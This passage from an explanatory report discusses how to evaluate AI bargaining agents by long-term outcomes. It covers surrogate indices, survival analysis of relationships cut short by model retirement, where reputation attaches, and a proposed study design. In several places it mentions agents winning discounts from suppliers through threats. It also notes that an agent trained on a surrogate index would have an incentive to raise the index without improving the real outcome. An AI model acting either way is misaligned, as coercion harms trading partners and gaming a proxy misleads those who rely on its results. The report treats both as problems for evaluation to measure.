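| Supplier's rating, from 1 to 5 | −0.5 | +6 points | −3 points |
| **Predicted effect on renewal** | | | **−12 points** |

The prediction depends on three assumptions. The experiment must assign the treatment fairly, which randomisation ensures. The early measures together must capture the treatment's whole effect, as Prentice required. And the early measures must predict the late outcome equally well in both sets of data.

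Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. They took the experiment from one place, Riverside, and the weights from three others. Over nine years, the programme had raised Riverside's average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Here is what a researcher would have estimated earlier:

| Data available | Average effect so far | Index's forecast of the nine-year effect |
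|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect faded, so the average after 18 months was nearly twice the final figure. The index allowed for the fading and came very close to it. But the researchers could tell that 18 months was enough only because they had all nine years of data. Without the assumption that the early measures capture everything, the same 18 months of data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points. The researchers propose building a library of indices that have worked for particular kinds of programme. Nobody has one for bargaining agents, and forecasting renewals from prices is harder than forecasting employment from earlier employment.

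The weights can mislead if the early and late outcomes share a hidden cause. Suppliers with healthy finances might give bigger discounts and also stay in business longer. Discounts would then be correlated with renewals in old records, and the index would give an agent a higher score for discounts it had won by threats. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring such causes leads researchers to overestimate long-term effects, and can make them miss a fall in long-term retention when short-term use rises.

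For this reason, the experts at the workshop preferred to learn the weights from past experiments, although few platforms have run enough long experiments to do so. They also warned that an index can stop predicting the long-run outcome once people try to raise it. For example, if engagement after seven days has predicted engagement after sixty, a team can send everyone a notification on the seventh day and raise seven-day engagement without raising sixty-day engagement. An agent trained on a surrogate index would have the same incentive.

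Still, an index can be better than short-term results alone. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers chose which customers to target and judged the choice by revenue over 18 months. Choosing by revenue from the first one to six months was not detectably better than existing practice. But after the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment effect matched those from actual 18-month revenue.

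### Relationships that the study cuts short

So far, continuation has been a yes-or-no outcome, which doesn't distinguish a relationship that ends in month two from one that ends in month eleven. Measuring the time until a relationship ends keeps that information. It also allows for relationships that were still going when the evaluator stopped observing them, which statisticians call censored.

Suppose an evaluator follows 100 pairs of agents. In the first month, 20 pairs end. The evaluator then withdraws 10 of the surviving pairs because a provider has replaced the model that one agent used. Of the remaining 70, 14 end in the second month. There are three ways to count the withdrawn pairs:

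| Treatment of the 10 withdrawn pairs | Calculation | Share surviving two months |
|---|---|---|
| Count them until they leave | 80/100 × 56/70 | .64 |
| Count them as endings | 56/100 | .56 |
| Leave them out altogether | 56/90 | .62 |

The first method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which multiplies the survival rates of successive periods:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of pairs still under observation in a period, and d is the number that end in that period. Counting withdrawals as endings attributes the provider's decision to the agents. Leaving out the ten withdrawn pairs understates the survival rate for the first month, because all ten survived it.

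The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that the withdrawn pairs would have ended at the same rate as the others, so two of the ten would have ended in the second month. This is reasonable if the provider retires a model everywhere on a date it announced long before, but wrong if the firm replaced the model because its partners were complaining. If eight of the ten would have ended, the estimate of .64 is too high, and the true figure is .58. A rival agent whose firm never replaces models and whose true survival is .60 would then unfairly rank below this one.

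Following more pairs doesn't remove this bias, but the evaluator can calculate the lowest and highest possible shares. The share is .56 if all ten withdrawn pairs would have ended and .66 if none would have. It also helps to record why each model was replaced and any complaints made beforehand, or to keep the old model running for a random sample of its partners.

### Models that leave before the results arrive

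Replacement is a practical problem because models are now withdrawn within months of release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT subscribers in April 2026 and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for that October. Quartz (2026) reported in May that subscribers could keep using GPT-5.3 for only three more months. In the packaging example, the milder agent overtakes the hard bargainer in the seventh month. If both had run on a model with GPT-5.5's schedule, the study would have ended with the hard bargainer still ahead.

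Developers can often keep a model for longer than ChatGPT's users can. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept them in its API, which lets developers build models into their own software (OpenAI, 2026). It did the same with GPT-5.1 on March 11, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But an agent also depends on the software around the model. OpenAI gave developers just under six months' notice that its Agent Builder product would close on November 30, 2026, according to *Deprecations*.

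A provider can change a model without renaming it. It-daily's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant and Retires GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant on April 23 and adjusted it throughout May. An evaluator who tested it in April and recorded its relationships in June might have compared two rather different agents. Evaluators should use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and otherwise repeat a short part of the test every week to detect changes.

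### Whose reputation is it?

If the manufacturer replaces the model behind its hard bargainer, suppliers may not notice, because they know the manufacturer's name and account and remember its threats. The new model then starts with the bad reputation the old one earned, and the later costs of the old model's bargaining appear in the new model's record.

A reputation could belong to the model, to the deployed agent (the model with its instructions, memory and tools), or to the firm that uses it. An evaluator can tell which by changing one at a time. Suppose a supplier quotes the hard bargainer's firm 4% above its usual price. If the surcharge remains after the firm changes the model and the instructions, but disappears when the same agent orders under another firm's name, the reputation belongs to the firm. If the supplier surcharges every firm that uses a certain model, the reputation belongs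 to the model, but this requires suppliers to know which model they are dealing with, which they seldom do.

In ordinary trade, it is probably best to attach reputations to firms. A firm chooses the model, writes the instructions and can pay compensation, and it can't escape a bad record by renaming its agent. But someone choosing between models needs to know what the model itself contributes, and one firm's renewals also depend on its instructions and how promptly it pays. Separating the model's effect from the firm's would require data in which each model is used by several firms and each firm uses several models.

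### A study design

No published study has yet tested AI agents for cooperativeness and then followed them through their early deals to later ones with partners who were free to leave. For such a study, an evaluator could recruit about 85 agents with different models and instructions, which would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .30 between a test and a later outcome. Each agent would take the test with an empty memory before making any deals. The evaluator would not show the scores to anyone who will deal with the agents.

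The evaluator then randomly assigns each agent a dozen partners, and each partner several agents. For the first deal, the evaluator records the price, whether the two sides agreed, and the partner's rating. The evaluator records later outcomes at one, three, six and twelve months, having fixed these windows in advance and named one as the main result. Without that choice, the chance of finding at least one "significant" correlation across the four windows could be as high as 19%, even if there were no real relationship.

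Partners must be free to leave from the start and have somewhere to go. At each window, the evaluator offers them the same business elsewhere on slightly better terms and records who accepts. The evaluator also logs every offer, refusal, delay and complaint in order, and must define retaliation beforehand, for example as worse terms or a refusal within two dealings of a hostile move. A price rise might only reflect higher costs, so the evaluator compares it with what the same partner charges other agents that week. If quarrels are rare, the evaluator can make one payment late in each relationship, provided the partners have agreed to take part in such a study.

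The last step is to check whether the ranking of agents changes between windows. A low correlation between month one and month six may reflect only noise. To measure the noise, the evaluator splits each agent's partners into two random halves, ranks the agents on each half, and calculates how reliable each window's scores are. The correlation between the windows, corrected for noise, is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability in month one × reliability in month six)

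Suppose the observed correlation is .50. If the reliability is .50 in both months, the corrected correlation is 1, and there is no evidence that any agent has really changed rank. If the reliability is .80, the corrected correlation is about .63, and the ranking has changed a good deal.

The evaluator can use the same data to check whether the deal outcome can substitute for the later ones. If the test still predicts continuation among agents with equal deal outcomes, the deal outcome misses something that matters about them. To find out whether hard bargaining itself drives partners away, the evaluator could also run each agent in two versions, one told to bargain harder, and randomly assign partners to the versions. This would produce 85 small experiments, enough to see whether versions that win better deals also lose more partners.

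### Simulating or waiting

A simulation could finish this study in days, before the provider retires the model. But the simulation's designer would decide how partners respond to bad treatment, as in the vending machine tests, and that response is much of what the study is meant to measure.

Running a simulation more times reduces noise but doesn't correct for differences between simulated and real partners. Suppose agents' true success with simulated partners correlates .50 with their true success with real ones. The simulation's scores then can't be expected to correlate more than .50 with real success, however many runs are averaged. A small study with real partners, even if its scores had a reliability of only .36, would correlate .60 with real success (the square root of .36) and so rank the agents better. If more realistic simulated partners raised the first correlation to .80, the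 simulation would rank the agents better than the small study, given enough runs.

Finding out which case applies requires some real follow-up. The experts at the platforms' workshop likewise concluded that validating a surrogate index takes at least a few long experiments, and that even a few are very informative. An evaluator could simulate all 85 agents, follow 20 of them in real trade for a year, and compare the two rankings. With only 20 agents, a correlation of .50 would have a 95% confidence interval from about .07 to .77, so the comparison could show that a simulation is useless but not that it is good. Each new group of agents would add to the evidence, if the simulation stayed the same.

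Simulation is also unnecessary in some markets. Two programs that trade computing time might deal with each other 200 times in an afternoon, so an evaluator can just watch them. Waits are long in markets with physical goods, monthly bills and people who decide whether to renew, and the partners in those markets are the hardest to simulate.
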